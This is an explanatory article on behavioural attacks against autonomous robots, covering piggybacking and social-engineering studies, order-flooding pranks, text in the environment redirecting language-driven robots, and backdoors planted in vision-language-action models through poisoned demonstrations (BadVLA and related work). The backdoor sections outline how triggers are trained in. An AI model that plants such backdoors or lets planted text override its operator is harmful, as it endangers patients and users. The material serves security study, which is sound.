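# Behavioural attacks on autonomous robots: misused access, false sensing and manipulated decisions

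## What is a behavioural attack on a robot?

A behavioural attack makes a robot act harmfully through its normal functions, without breaking into its hardware, software or network. The targets are autonomous robots, such as delivery robots, robotaxis, drones and hospital assistants, which sense their surroundings and choose their own movements. Their behaviour depends on the orders they receive and what their sensors detect, so a person who controls either can often control the behaviour.

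Two pieces of research on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot show the difference. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reported that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme had found a way to take complete control of a G1 from Bluetooth range. The public record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), classes it as a missing identity check on a critical function. An attacker who exploits it can run any command on the robot. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, made a G1 collide using only task requests of the kind any user may submit. They looked for an extra task that the robot could complete safely, but that would leave its body in a state from which its collision-avoidance software could not bring it safely through the task it already had. Their rules barred the attacker from running code on the robot, altering its safety software, feeding its sensors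 false signals, hijacking its communications or tampering with the machine.

### The control loop

An autonomous robot works in a cycle. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots run by large AI models, write the cycle in symbols. Without the extra stages they include for hidden reasoning and the machine's mechanical condition, it is:

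(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → pₜ → aₜ → xₜ₊₁ → oₜ₊₁

The letter t counts repetitions of the cycle. Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a box of medicine from the pharmacy to a third-floor ward. The task, u, is the nurse's order. The robot's stored information, mₜ, includes the floor plan and a record of the journey so far. Its sensor readings, oₜ, are camera images, laser-scanner distances and a count of wheel turns.

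The software uses all this to build the world state, sₜ, which is the robot's internal account of where it is and what surrounds it. Here, the robot is in the ground-floor corridor, ten metres short of the lift, and a person is approaching on the left. The plan, pₜ, is to keep right, ride the lift to the third floor and unlock the box at the nurses' desk. The action, aₜ, is the next small step of that plan, a slight turn to the right at lower speed. The movement changes the world to xₜ₊₁, in which the robot is half a metre further on and the person has stepped aside. The sensors record the change in new readings, oₜ₊₁, and the cycle starts again.

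The planner works from the world state sₜ, not from the corridor itself, so even a flawless plan will go wrong if sₜ is false. Errors can also grow. Liu and colleagues point out that a small mistake in one movement changes what the sensors record next, and the next movement starts from a worse position.

### Three routes into the loop

Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, named three ways to put an intact robot to harmful use, each at its own point in the loop: through its privileged access, its sensing and its deliberation.

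Privileged access is anything a robot or its user is allowed to do that a stranger is not. The hospital robot is allowed to enter the pharmacy and ride the staff lift, and the nurse is allowed to give it orders. An attacker can exploit these permissions by hiding something in the box or by giving a valid order for a bad purpose. He manipulates the task u, or uses the robot's freedom to carry out aₜ in places he is not allowed to enter, and every stage in between can work as designed.

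An attack through sensing makes sₜ false. In sensor spoofing, the attacker sends a sensor a false physical signal, such as light that makes the laser scanner register an obstacle that is not there, so oₜ is wrong. With an adversarial object, the camera correctly records a real pattern but the recognition software misreads it, so the error arises between oₜ and sₜ.

Deliberation is the part of the control that chooses goals, plans and next actions, so it sits between sₜ and aₜ. An attacker can manipulate it even when the world state is accurate. If someone parks a trolley across the corridor, the robot is right to register a blocked corridor and look for another route, but that route may be the one the attacker wanted it to take. The wording of an order can also influence the choices of a robot that takes instructions in language.

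Real attacks combine the routes. The errand Bao and colleagues inserted was a legitimate use of a customer's access, and it did damage because the robot's scheduler accepted it without checking where it would leave the robot for the next job.

Some terms from computer security help distinguish these cases. The adversary is the person or group who intends the harm. An attack surface is a point where an adversary can influence the system, such as the order screen or the stretch of corridor in front of the camera. A trust boundary is where information passes into a part of the system with more power to decide or act, as when a camera image becomes an entry in the world state or a plan becomes a movement. Privilege is the holder's power to decide or act.

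An adversary's knowledge of a robot is separate from his access to it. Liu and colleagues describe adversaries ranging from those who can only talk to the robot, show it things and watch the result, to those who hold the internal parameters of its AI model. Bao and colleagues assumed an unusual combination, in which the attacker knows the robot's safety software and settings, perhaps from buying and dismantling an identical machine, as well as the layout of the room and the robot's task. On the day of the attack, he has no more access than any other customer. This takes a lot of preparation, but it is feasible when the robot is on sale to the public and the room is open to visitors.

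### Security and safety

Security concerns intentional harm, while safety also covers unintentional harm. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that Chinese uses a single word for both. They give the example of LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure and then the same collision, so someone who inspects only the wreckage may be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack.

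Feng and colleagues respond by merging the two ideas. They define a safe robot as one that stays controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with what people intend under both random faults and deliberate attacks. Liu and colleagues keep the ideas separate and recommend recording the adversary, the point of entry and the physical result separately. Separating them seems better for behavioural attacks, because intention changes the odds of failure. Engineers can estimate how often a random fault will occur and build in a margin against it, but an adversary searches for the rare conditions that cause failure. Bao and colleagues wrote a program that does this by trying candidate errands in simulation and concentrating on those that came closest to causing a failure. The low chance of a robot reaching such a state by accident therefore offers little protection against an attack.

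Colledanchise used a broader definition, counting accidents among his "behavior threats". In one of his hypothetical cases, a woman in Kansas asks her self-driving car to take her blind father to Manhattan, meaning the nearby town, and the car takes him to New York. He expected such accidents to outnumber deliberate attacks, since robots will have more inexperienced or careless users than enemies. Under the definition used here, the Kansas case is a safety failure because it has no adversary. If someone deliberately exploited the same ambiguity to get rid of the father, it would be a security failure, even though the car would be unchanged.

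### Where the idea was set out, and on what evidence

Michele Colledanchise wrote the paper at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa and put a first version online in March 2021. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a two-page comment that November, and Colledanchise describes the longer preprint as the extended version of that comment. Researchers already knew about threats to a robot's hardware and software. He argued that threats to its behaviour form another class, which conventional security tools may be slow to recognise. He considered them especially worrying because the attacker needs no knowledge of cybersecurity.

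The paper's evidence is slight. All eight of its numbered examples are hypothetical, and two of them illustrate the older hardware and software threats. He also staged two small demonstrations. In one, he replaced a fire extinguisher with a printed picture of it, which Google's image-recognition service labelled a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%. In the other, he hijacked a robot by placing obstacles on its path. He did not report the number of trials or a failure rate. The 94% is the program's confidence in its label for one picture, not the share of attempts that succeed.

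The real incidents he could cite were mostly assaults. Someone decapitated hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia in 2015, and others beat or smeared robots in California, Moscow and Osaka. He conceded that such attacks are physical and easy to notice, since the robot stops working. His claim that later attacks would target the robot's "intelligence" was a forecast. One successful demonstration is enough to show that a trick is possible, and the paper shows about that much, but it gives no basis for judging how often the trick would work or against which robots.

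Experiments came later, and most of them concern robots run by large AI models. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack studies in that field, some of them on network intrusion. One dates from 2022, one from 2023, five from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. They warn that such counts measure how much attention researchers pay to a subject, not how often attacks happen.

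### The boundary with hardware and network intrusion

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of two humanoid and two four-legged Unitree models. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker could gain complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could search for others in range and infect them. This is a clear case of intrusion, because the attacker's instructions replace the owner's. Colledanchise imagined a behavioural attack in which criminals move cardboard boxes to divert a household robot from its route home. The boxes are real, the sensors register them correctly and the route planner works as intended.

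An attacker can hack or trick a robot from far away or up close, so distance does not separate the two kinds of attack. A malicious order can come from another country, and much hacking happens nearby. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from close by, and only eight required them to touch the hardware.

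A better test is whether the robot's parts, code and messages would pass an inspection after the attack, which also helps show what kind of remedy is needed. Unitree was able to respond to Laflamme's intrusion with corrected software, released on 1 September 2026. The update reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it himself. The weakness that Bao and colleagues found is harder to correct. The robot may not turn away in time if its collision-avoidance software responds too gently, but the motors may be unable to deliver the response if the software demands too strong a one. The right setting depends on the robot's posture and the room, so no fixed setting is adequate everywhere.

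The test leaves some cases in doubt. Colledanchise imagined a criminal who sticks a bomb to the outside of a warehouse robot, sets it to go off at one of the robot's ordinary signals, and lets the robot carry it indoors. The robot's own parts and code are unchanged, but an inspector would plainly find something wrong with the machine. It is probably best to treat this as misuse of access, like a dangerous parcel in a delivery robot's box, because the attacker needs the robot only for where it is allowed to go. Colledanchise also imagined a dishonest repairer who builds a hidden device into a robot's camera to steal data. This is a hardware attack because it alters a working part. Colledanchise set out to study attacks that leave the hardware intact, but he included robots that an attacker has physically modified to carry a gun.

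### What language models and VLAs changed

In *SoK*, a review of 96 papers, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three generations of robots. Early industrial robots repeated a programmed path. The second generation could map a building and calculate a route through it, but could not identify what the things in it were for. The newest robots can read, and they contain a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks.

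The foundation model may be a large language model, which works with text, or a vision-language model, which also handles images. Either usually serves as the robot's planner. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a robot told to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The robot interprets that particular room, works out what the speaker wants and makes a plan on the spot.

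This flexibility widens the third route. Suppose a sign in the hospital corridor reads "Deliveries: use the rear entrance". In a second-generation robot, the sign appears in the readings oₜ only as shape and colour, so its words never reach the plan. A robot with a vision-language model can read the sign, and its planner takes words as input, including the nurse's order. Text that used to be only data can now change where the robot goes, which Liu and colleagues describe as content acquiring "physical authority". The same is true of retrieved web pages, saved notes from earlier tasks and messages from other robots, which all enter the loop through mₜ.

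The missing safeguard is what they call semantic authority, a rule about what a piece of information may change in the robot's goals or actions, separate from what the information means. The sign may be true, polite and useful to visitors, so a filter for malicious language would not flag it, but it still should not override the nurse. Liu and colleagues observe that many attacks that trick the language model in text fail in the physical world because the robot lacks the skill, cannot reach the object or is stopped by a collision limit.

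A VLA may never produce the world state sₜ or the plan pₜ in a form that a person or another program can read. In that case, the operator has only the input images, the instruction and the output movements, so a safeguard cannot work by reading the plan and has to check the movements instead.

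## How can a robot's access to buildings and people be misused?

People who would stop a stranger at the door will often let a delivery robot through. An attacker can use this to carry an object or recording device inside, to get people to open a door, or to get them to reveal or do something they should not. The robot may belong to the attacker or to someone else.

### Carrying something inside

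Colledanchise imagined a warehouse robot that delivers small packages to customers and returns with a bomb stuck to its outside. The criminal can attach the bomb while the robot is out in public, so he never has to get past the warehouse's security. Inspecting the robot's code would not reveal the bomb, because the code is unchanged and the robot is following its correct route back to the warehouse.

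Watching the robot's behaviour would not help either. Colledanchise proposes a runtime monitor, a program that watches a robot while it works, to raise an alarm when the robot takes too long to reach its destination. The warehouse robot would be back on time, so it would not trigger this alarm.

Colledanchise also suggests that an attacker who wants information could use a robot to carry a device that captures Wi-Fi traffic into a hospital or a private office. Sometimes the attacker would not need an extra device, since many robots already have cameras for navigation and microphones for responding to people. Postnikoff's master's thesis, *Robot Social Engineering* (University of Waterloo, 2020), describes a study in which people watched a video of a robot and then discussed what data it could collect. Most were surprised to learn that it had a 360-degree camera.

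A delivery robot's load may not be hard to reach. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a field study of delivery robots on city streets, records pedestrians casually opening the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants, apparently out of curiosity. The researchers don't report how often this happened. A passer-by who can open the lid could also add or remove items.

The case for robots as carriers rests on thought experiments and observations like this one. For getting through a locked door, there are experiments.

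### Getting people to open the door

In security, piggybacking means following an authorised person through a secured door with their consent but without permission to enter. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested this in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017) with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, at two Harvard student residences in March 2016. Residents need a swipe card to get in, and signs at each entrance tell them not to let others in behind them. Less than a week before the trials, students also received an email warning about thieves who get in this way.

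A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its phrases, beginning with "Hello! Would you let me in?" The study's 108 participants came to the door alone or in groups of two to five, making 72 trials. The robot had its ordinary appearance in some trials, while in others it carried a box of cookies and the branding of a fictional delivery company, Robot Grub, and also said it was making a delivery.

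People on their own were much more likely to admit the robot when it was disguised as a delivery robot. Of these people, 16 of 21 let the delivery robot in, compared with 3 of 16 for the plain robot. Groups were willing to admit either. Many people who met the plain robot at the entrance said they could not tell what it was for, but nobody gave that as a reason when it had cookies.

*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test in Ghent with Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. The building had a public library on its lower floors and a research institute above. Staff opened the institute's door with personal badges and had strict instructions to let nobody else through. Eight of 20 people let the robot in, four challenged it and refused, and eight ignored it. When it returned at lunchtime with a pizza,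 everyone it met let it in.

| Test | Plain robot admitted | Robot with food admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, people alone | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Harvard, groups | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Ghent, all encounters | 8 of 20 (40%) | all of about 12 |

The Ghent result has several possible explanations. The pizza gave the robot an obvious purpose, but it also occupied the hands the robot might have used to open the door, and the time of day had changed. Kaspersky's *Social exposure examining the underlying insecurities in the future of robotics* presents the work as joint research with Ghent University. Kaspersky sells security software, so it had a commercial interest in an alarming result.

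The most quoted finding from Harvard is that people usually helped the robot through the door even when they mentioned that it might be a bomb. Somebody mentioned this in 15 of the 72 trials, and the robot got help in 13 of those 15. When nobody mentioned a bomb, it got help in 29 of 57 trials. These figures do not show that suspicion made people more helpful. Booth and colleagues call the difference only a trend (p = 0.078), and they counted remarks made at the door together with answers to a later interview question about concerns. Some participants may not have thought of a bomb until the interview, and in 18 trials people declined it, so they had less opportunity to mention one. The finding does show that some of these students could imagine the robot was a bomb, and that this possibility seldom stopped them from letting it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed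 someone else would deal with the problem, particularly in a residence with its own guards.

According to *Automaton we trust*, the Harvard engineering school's own report on the study, Booth was troubled that only one person considered whether the robot was authorised to enter.

### Would a person with a parcel do as well?

These studies are small, so the true rates are very uncertain. Three of 16 people admitted the plain robot (95% confidence interval about 7% to 43%), and 16 of 21 admitted the delivery robot (about 55% to 89%). These ranges do not overlap, so the effect of the disguise is probably real.

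The same caution applies to one of the Harvard conclusions. Booth and colleagues also had the robot ask to be let out, to test whether the security rule was deterring people from letting it in. Four of 10 individuals helped it leave, about twice the rate for entering. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people were equally likely to help the robot enter or leave. With so few trials, the rule could have had a substantial effect that the study did not detect.

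Novelty is a more serious problem. Many participants stopped to photograph the robot, and one admitted that she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. This motive should fade as robots become familiar, but people may then let them in out of habit, having got used to making way for machines that are obviously at work. Published repeats of the door test with today's delivery robots or humanoids are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence is *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a street robot that showed bystanders when it was uncertain. Nine participants said they had enjoyed helping it, and ten said they trusted it more afterwards. This suggests that a robot that appears to need help can attract both help and trust, although the study did not test security.

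Engineers are designing robots to go through doors that people hold open for them. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that can press a door's button itself or pass through a door that a person is holding. In one set of ten trials, it had to get round an obstacle and then recognise a held door, and it succeeded in nine. Its software has to work out whether the door is open, but an open door does not show that the person holding it has any right to let a robot in.

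The main gap in both door studies is that neither compared the robot with a person carrying the same box to the same door. Booth and colleagues knew of no research on how often students let human strangers in. Their closest figure came from American airports in 1999, where undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, a higher success rate than the robot had in any condition at Harvard. Airport workers in 1999 are a poor comparison for students in 2016, but the figure makes it hard to argue that people trust robots more than they trust strangers. Booth and colleagues also counted every successful entry as overtrust, including any where people let the robot in to be polite or for fun.

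This matters less for a building's security than for psychology. Even a robot that was no better than a courier at getting inside would appeal to an attacker, who could stay out of sight, keep a camera running and lose only the robot if someone called the guards.

### Getting people to talk or obey

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or acting against their own interests. *Robot Social Engineering* (Postnikoff and Goldberg, 2018), a short paper with the same title as the later thesis, applied the term to social robots, which can persuade, command obedience and lie. Postnikoff later described what a robot adds to social engineering by humans. Its cameras and microphones can record without looking out of place, and people may mistake a delivery company's colours on its body for credentials. An outsider who takes control of a familiar robot also gains the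 trust people have in it. Taking control may require hacking, but anyone who owns a suitable robot can use the other two advantages.

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, tested whether a robot could follow a confidence trickster's usual sequence of gathering information, building trust and then exploiting it. Sixty-one people in Italy each spent time alone with iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child. The robot began with a few minutes of small talk, and an experimenter controlled when it spoke. During the conversation it asked the kind of questions websites use to reset passwords, such as a date of birth or a pet's name, and 92% of participants answered all of them.

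The robot then offered hints in a treasure hunt with a €7.50 prize, and participants almost always looked in the hiding places it pointed to. Those who found all five hidden eggs could keep the money or gamble it on finding a sixth, which would double the prize. The robot encouraged them to gamble. All 37 did, and 16 won.

*Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, Aroyo's doctoral thesis, reports the study in full, and its details make these results less dramatic. The robot's hints were always correct, so following them was sensible. The gamble was slightly unfavourable, since with 16 winners in 37 the average payout would have been about €6.50, but the sum was small and some participants just wanted to keep playing. Before the robot asked its personal questions, participants had signed a consent form that promised confidentiality and had given the institute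 their age, family and work details in a questionnaire. They also said they would have told a person the same things. The experiment shows that a robot can collect such information where people feel safe, but it cannot show that the robot had an advantage over a human interviewer because it did not include one for comparison.

Five participants said that they felt more open with the robot because a machine could have no ulterior motive or prejudice, but the person controlling it can have both. The participants who gambled and lost felt a closer rapport with the robot afterwards, so a victim's annoyance may not be a reliable warning sign.

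Participants made the same mistake about who was behind the robot in an experiment by Salem and colleagues, which Postnikoff reinterprets as social engineering. Forty people visited what they were told was a friend's house, where a robot made odd requests. Thirty-six threw away a stack of letters, 27 poured orange juice on a plant, and all 40 used a password supplied by the robot to log into the friend's laptop. They complied about as often when the robot had just been making obvious mistakes. Several explained that they thought the owner had authorised the requests. If people usually reason this way, a robot needs no authority of its own, because they infer it from the fact that someone allowed the robot to be there. *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance* supports this reading. Its participants had to decide whether to let a robot photograph their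 identity documents, and they relied heavily on the setting to work out its role.

Laboratory studies cannot easily separate this inferred authority from the experimenter's. In another of the Ghent tests, all four participants obeyed a robot that told them to plug a stray USB stick into a computer, and three opened a sealed envelope for it. Wolfert and colleagues warn that the number is small and that the robot may have been standing in for the researchers who set the task. An attacker could exploit the same confusion in an office, where employees may take a robot's request as coming from their employer. The experiments do not show how long that would work on people who met the robot every day.

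### What a check at the door can catch

One group at Harvard asked the robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card, and let it in after it repeated its request to enter. Booth and colleagues take the question as a sign that buildings need a way to check the credentials of a robot and of anyone operating it remotely. A check on the robot's identity, sender and errand would have stopped Robot Grub, which was not a real business, though it had a website. Residents could also follow a simple rule of not holding the door for robots, since authorised ones could get through by themselves.

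Telling people to be careful is a weaker remedy. The Harvard students had been warned by signs and a recent email, and the Ghent staff had explicit orders, but some people in both groups still let the robot in. Booth and colleagues think people would become warier if they heard about a real breach by a robot, which is plausible but untested.

An identity check would not stop the warehouse robot, because it does belong to the warehouse and is returning from a delivery. Somebody has to inspect the inside of its box and, in this case, the outside of the robot too. The inspection has to happen at the entrance, because anyone can reach the robot while it is on a public street. This is slow and uses some of the labour that the robot was meant to save, so it probably makes sense only where the possible harm is severe. It also does not stop a robot from recording with its own cameras, so the building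 would need rules on what visiting robots may record.

Neither check should remain valid after the visit ends. A robot that was harmless on its first visit needs a new check when it returns, because someone could have tampered with it on the pavement in the meantime. Each inner door also needs its own decision, preferably tied to the errand, since a robot delivering a parcel to reception has no reason to enter the pharmacy. Otherwise, one person who politely lets the robot in at the front entrance can end up authorising everything it does inside, because people who meet it later will assume that somebody has already checked.

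Security researchers do not always treat misuse of a robot's access as an attack. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) includes a table of common attacks on machines that help older and disabled people, many of whom live alone. For robots, the table lists false sensor signals, altered commands, misleading inputs to recognition software and network break-ins. It has no entry for a robot that someone wrongly lets in, or for one that persuades its user to do something.

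## What harm can an authorised user, customer or trainer cause?

A check at a hospital door can confirm that a robot belongs to a courier company and that a real customer sent it, but not what the customer intends. Anyone with an account can order a taxi, and a nurse might be assigned to teach a new robot to lift patients. If one of them means harm, the system will still identify them, confirm that they are allowed to give the order, and carry it out.

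A customer can cause harm by combining many harmless requests, and a trainer can cause it by changing how a robot will behave for everyone who uses it later. A robot might learn to refuse orders that are harmful in themselves, but these cases are harder because each order or lesson looks ordinary.

### A thousand pizzas and fifty robotaxis

Colledanchise imagined a criminal who uses a program to order 1,000 pizzas from 50 fully autonomous pizzerias during rush hour. The pizzas go to different homes near a hospital, and the delivery traffic traps the ambulances. This is a physical denial of service, an attack that uses valid requests or obstacles to make robots block a place or stop serving. The name comes from distributed denial of service, or DDoS, in which many computers flood a website with requests until ordinary visitors cannot reach it.

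Each pizzeria would receive about 20 orders, which might look like a busy evening. It could check that every address and payment was valid, but it would not know that 49 competitors were sending vehicles to the same few streets. Colledanchise concluded that the attack would be hard to detect because it is distributed. He did not estimate how many vehicles would stop traffic, and 1,000 deliveries spread over a district might only slow it.

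A small version of this happened in San Francisco in July 2025. Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered about 50 people at dusk on what he called the city's longest dead-end street, and they all ordered cars at the same time from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Walz, quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee for each ride and eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning.

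Nearly all of this comes from Walz, who announced the prank that October and posted pictures of it. Alphabet had not commented when SFist (2025) covered the story. Ten months later, neither Waymo nor California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded to Hong (2026) for *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*. The street is also uncertain, since Hoodline (2025) places it near Coit Tower, while SFist guessed that it was near the Presidio, on another side of the city. Walz said that 50 people had ordered a car, which headlines reported as 50 cars.

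The prank seems to have done little harm. Walz said three or four human drivers laughed and drove around. The same orders on a hospital's access road could have delayed an ambulance, and they would have cost the group about $250 in fees.

The cars were gone after ten minutes, but Waymo's shutdown lasted all night, so it denied service to residents for longer than the prank did. The shutdown was still a reasonable precaution, since the company could not know whether the group would order again, and Walz himself said that Waymo had handled it well. But an attacker could deliberately provoke the same precaution to stop the service in a neighbourhood.

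Better protection for the cars' computers would not have prevented the prank, because the orders came from real customers using the service normally. Hong nevertheless presents it as a sign that robotaxis need better cybersecurity.

### Was the Moscow traffic jam a hack?

Three years earlier, false orders had caused a traffic jam of human-driven taxis. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022) quotes a statement from the ride-hailing company Yandex Taxi that "several dozen drivers received bulk orders" to Moscow's Fili district on the morning of 1 September 2022. Traffic on part of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main avenue, stood still for about 40 minutes.

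Other accounts describe a larger event. Holroyd's *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* describes hundreds of drivers and cites a Forbes report that the jam lasted more than two hours. The Runway, a website of the Australian air force, repeats a figure of three hours. Yandex had reason to play the event down and the attackers had reason to exaggerate it, so its true size is unclear.

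The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility and said it had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group. According to DIGIT, Anonymous said it had breached the Yandex app to create the orders. If that is true, the jam began with an intrusion. But a group could produce the same orders by opening ordinary accounts and calling taxis that nobody meant to take. That would be misuse of the service, as in San Francisco.

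The public evidence doesn't establish whether the attackers bypassed Yandex's security or misused ordinary customer access. Yandex confirmed that the orders were fake but not who placed them or how. The Runway's summary says only that the attackers "probably" got round the company's security, while the National Law Review compares the event to flooding a website. Yandex said it had improved its algorithm for detecting and preventing such attacks. That sounds more like looking for suspicious order patterns than fixing a security flaw, but the company could have done both.

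Either way, the attack did not require autonomous vehicles. Each driver had an order from a system he normally trusted, and he could not tell that dozens of colleagues had the same one until he reached the queue. Yandex also had to compensate its drivers for the lost time, which a robotaxi company would not have to do.

### Limits on orders, and what they cost honest crowds

A rate limit restricts how many orders one account can place in a given time. It would stop a criminal from ordering 1,000 pizzas through one account, but it would not have helped in San Francisco, where each person needed to order only one car. A criminal could also get around the limit by spreading the orders over many accounts or, as in the pizza example, many companies.

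A deposit makes each false order more expensive. If Waymo had held $50 instead of charging $5, the prank would have cost $2,500, and Walz might have had trouble finding 50 volunteers. A criminal gang or a hostile state could easily pay that. If the company returns the deposit when the passenger boards, attackers can get it back by riding round the block. A deposit would also hurt honest customers who cannot find the car in time or do not have $50 to spare.

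A cap on the number of cars in one street at once is more promising because it limits the jam directly, whoever placed the orders. But it can still leave people without a service. Suppose Waymo allowed five cars in a street at once, and 50 people leaving a concert each took two minutes to board. The last would leave after about 20 minutes. If 50 pranksters each left a car standing for ten minutes, they would occupy the five places for 100 minutes, and a genuine customer could have to wait behind them. Waymo could shorten the time each car waits, but a passenger who uses a wheelchair may need the full ten minutes.

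Walz, who organised the prank, guessed that for Waymo it was not much different from the end of a big concert. Fifty orders from one street do look the same in both cases until the cars arrive and people either board or don't. A company could send the first few cars and send the rest only if people get in. This would slightly delay rides for genuine crowds, and attackers could defeat it by having the first few people take their rides.

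A cap also limits only the company that sets it. If each of the 50 pizzerias sent no more than one vehicle to a street, there could still be 50 there. Preventing that would require a shared count, perhaps kept by the city, and the companies would have to reveal where their vehicles were going. A shared count seems worthwhile around hospitals and fire stations, where people can die if a road is blocked. On an ordinary street, the harm to honest customers could easily exceed the harm from an occasional prank.

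### The nurse who teaches a painful lift

Some robots learn a task by watching a person do it, a method called programming by demonstration. In another of Colledanchise's examples, a nurse in an eldercare home teaches a new robot to lift patients who cannot move by themselves, and deliberately shows it a lift that causes pain. The nurse is the right person to train the robot, and the robot learns the lesson correctly.

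He supported the example with a study in which nurses committed 86% of the murders by healthcare professionals. The figure describes the occupations of a very small number of murderers, so it does not show that such attacks are likely. The high share may partly reflect that nurses are numerous and spend a lot of time with patients.

His technical point is stronger. He wrote in 2021 that robots could not tell whether a demonstration concealed a malicious purpose, and the way they learn explains why. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes demonstrations as pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is the situation and *a* is what the demonstrator did in it. Behavioural cloning adjusts the software's parameters until its output in situation *s* is close to *a*, but the pair doesn't record why the nurse chose that movement.

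The patient's pain may also be missing from s, since a camera pointed at the robot's arms does not record it. Better sensors would not necessarily help, because if the camera shows the patient wincing while the nurse carries on lifting, the robot learns from that training pair to carry on when a patient winces.

More ambitious methods are meant to infer the demonstrator's goal from the movements. But the same lift could result from cruelty, haste, poor training or a medical need to move the patient painfully. Telling these apart requires knowledge of nursing and of the patient that the demonstration does not provide. A force limit that the trainer cannot change would prevent the most violent lifts, but lifting at a painful angle may not take unusual force. The surest check is probably to have a second nurse watch the robot lift a volunteer before it touches a patient.

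### Poisoned demonstrations

The people who run a care home know the nurse who teaches its robot by hand, but companies that build robots controlled by AI models may get demonstrations from strangers, because they need far more than their own staff can record. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* that such robots depend on large collections of demonstrations, some of them crowdsourced, and learn from them without any explicit check of what the movements mean. Deliberately corrupting these demonstrations is called data poisoning.

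A person who poisons a robot's training data can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular cup on the table. The robot's owner is less likely to notice a backdoor than data spoiled throughout, which would make the robot clumsy.

Suppose a company trains an arm on 200 demonstrations in which someone puts a bowl on a plate. The attacker adds two in which a blue cup is also on the table, and the arm ignores the bowl and puts the cup on the plate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write the training of such a model as the attempt to make this sum as small as possible:

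−E[log f(a | x)] over clean examples − E[log f(a′ | x′)] over poisoned examples

Here x is an image and instruction from a clean demonstration, a is the correct movement, and f(a | x) is the probability the model assigns to that movement. Primed letters are the poisoned versions, and E is the average over the examples. Each term shrinks as the model gets better at reproducing the movements in its group, clean or poisoned.

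The two terms need not conflict, because the cup distinguishes the groups. The model can learn to move the bowl when there is no cup and to move the cup when there is one. Zhang and colleagues describe the trigger as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the attacker's movement so well that the model relies on it. The model keeps what it learned from the clean examples, so it passes any test that does not include the cup.

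### BadVLA

*BadVLA* (2025) describes itself as the first work to expose backdoors in vision-language-action models (VLAs). Its attacker is a contractor whom the owner has hired to train the model, and who can therefore change both the training method and the data without having to break in.

The contractor first retrains the part of the model that processes images so that its output stays the same for normal images but changes greatly when the trigger is in view. The similarity between the outputs for an image with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. He then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest learns to do the normal task well but never encounters the unusual output that the trigger produces, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears.

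The researchers tested four variants of OpenVLA, an open-source model, on simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up and placing objects. Their triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without the trigger, the altered models completed 93% to 100% of tasks, about as many as the originals. With the trigger, they completed none in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task group, and 5% in the other two. SpatialVLA, another open-source model, succeeded 70% of the time on three simpler tasks without the trigger and never with it.

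These success figures measure only how often the attack makes the robot fail. The arm starts normally, then drifts off course and misses the object. The attacker cannot choose what the arm does instead. The researchers left targeted attacks for later work and did not use a physical robot.

Li and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and a third model, again in simulation. With an object as the trigger, all three failed at least about 98% of the time, so the basic finding does not depend on one team's tests. *BadVLA*'s comparison with a simpler form of data poisoning is less convincing. That form paired the trigger with random movements and produced models that failed every task even without the trigger. Later teams made data poisoning work, so an attacker may not need the more elaborate two-stage method.

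### From making a robot fail to making it obey

An attacker who wants a robot to carry out a particular task has to control a whole series of movements. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with four VLAs by poisoning one per cent of the demonstrations. The trigger was an extra object on the table, and the attacker's task was to put that object on a plate even though the instruction asked for something else.

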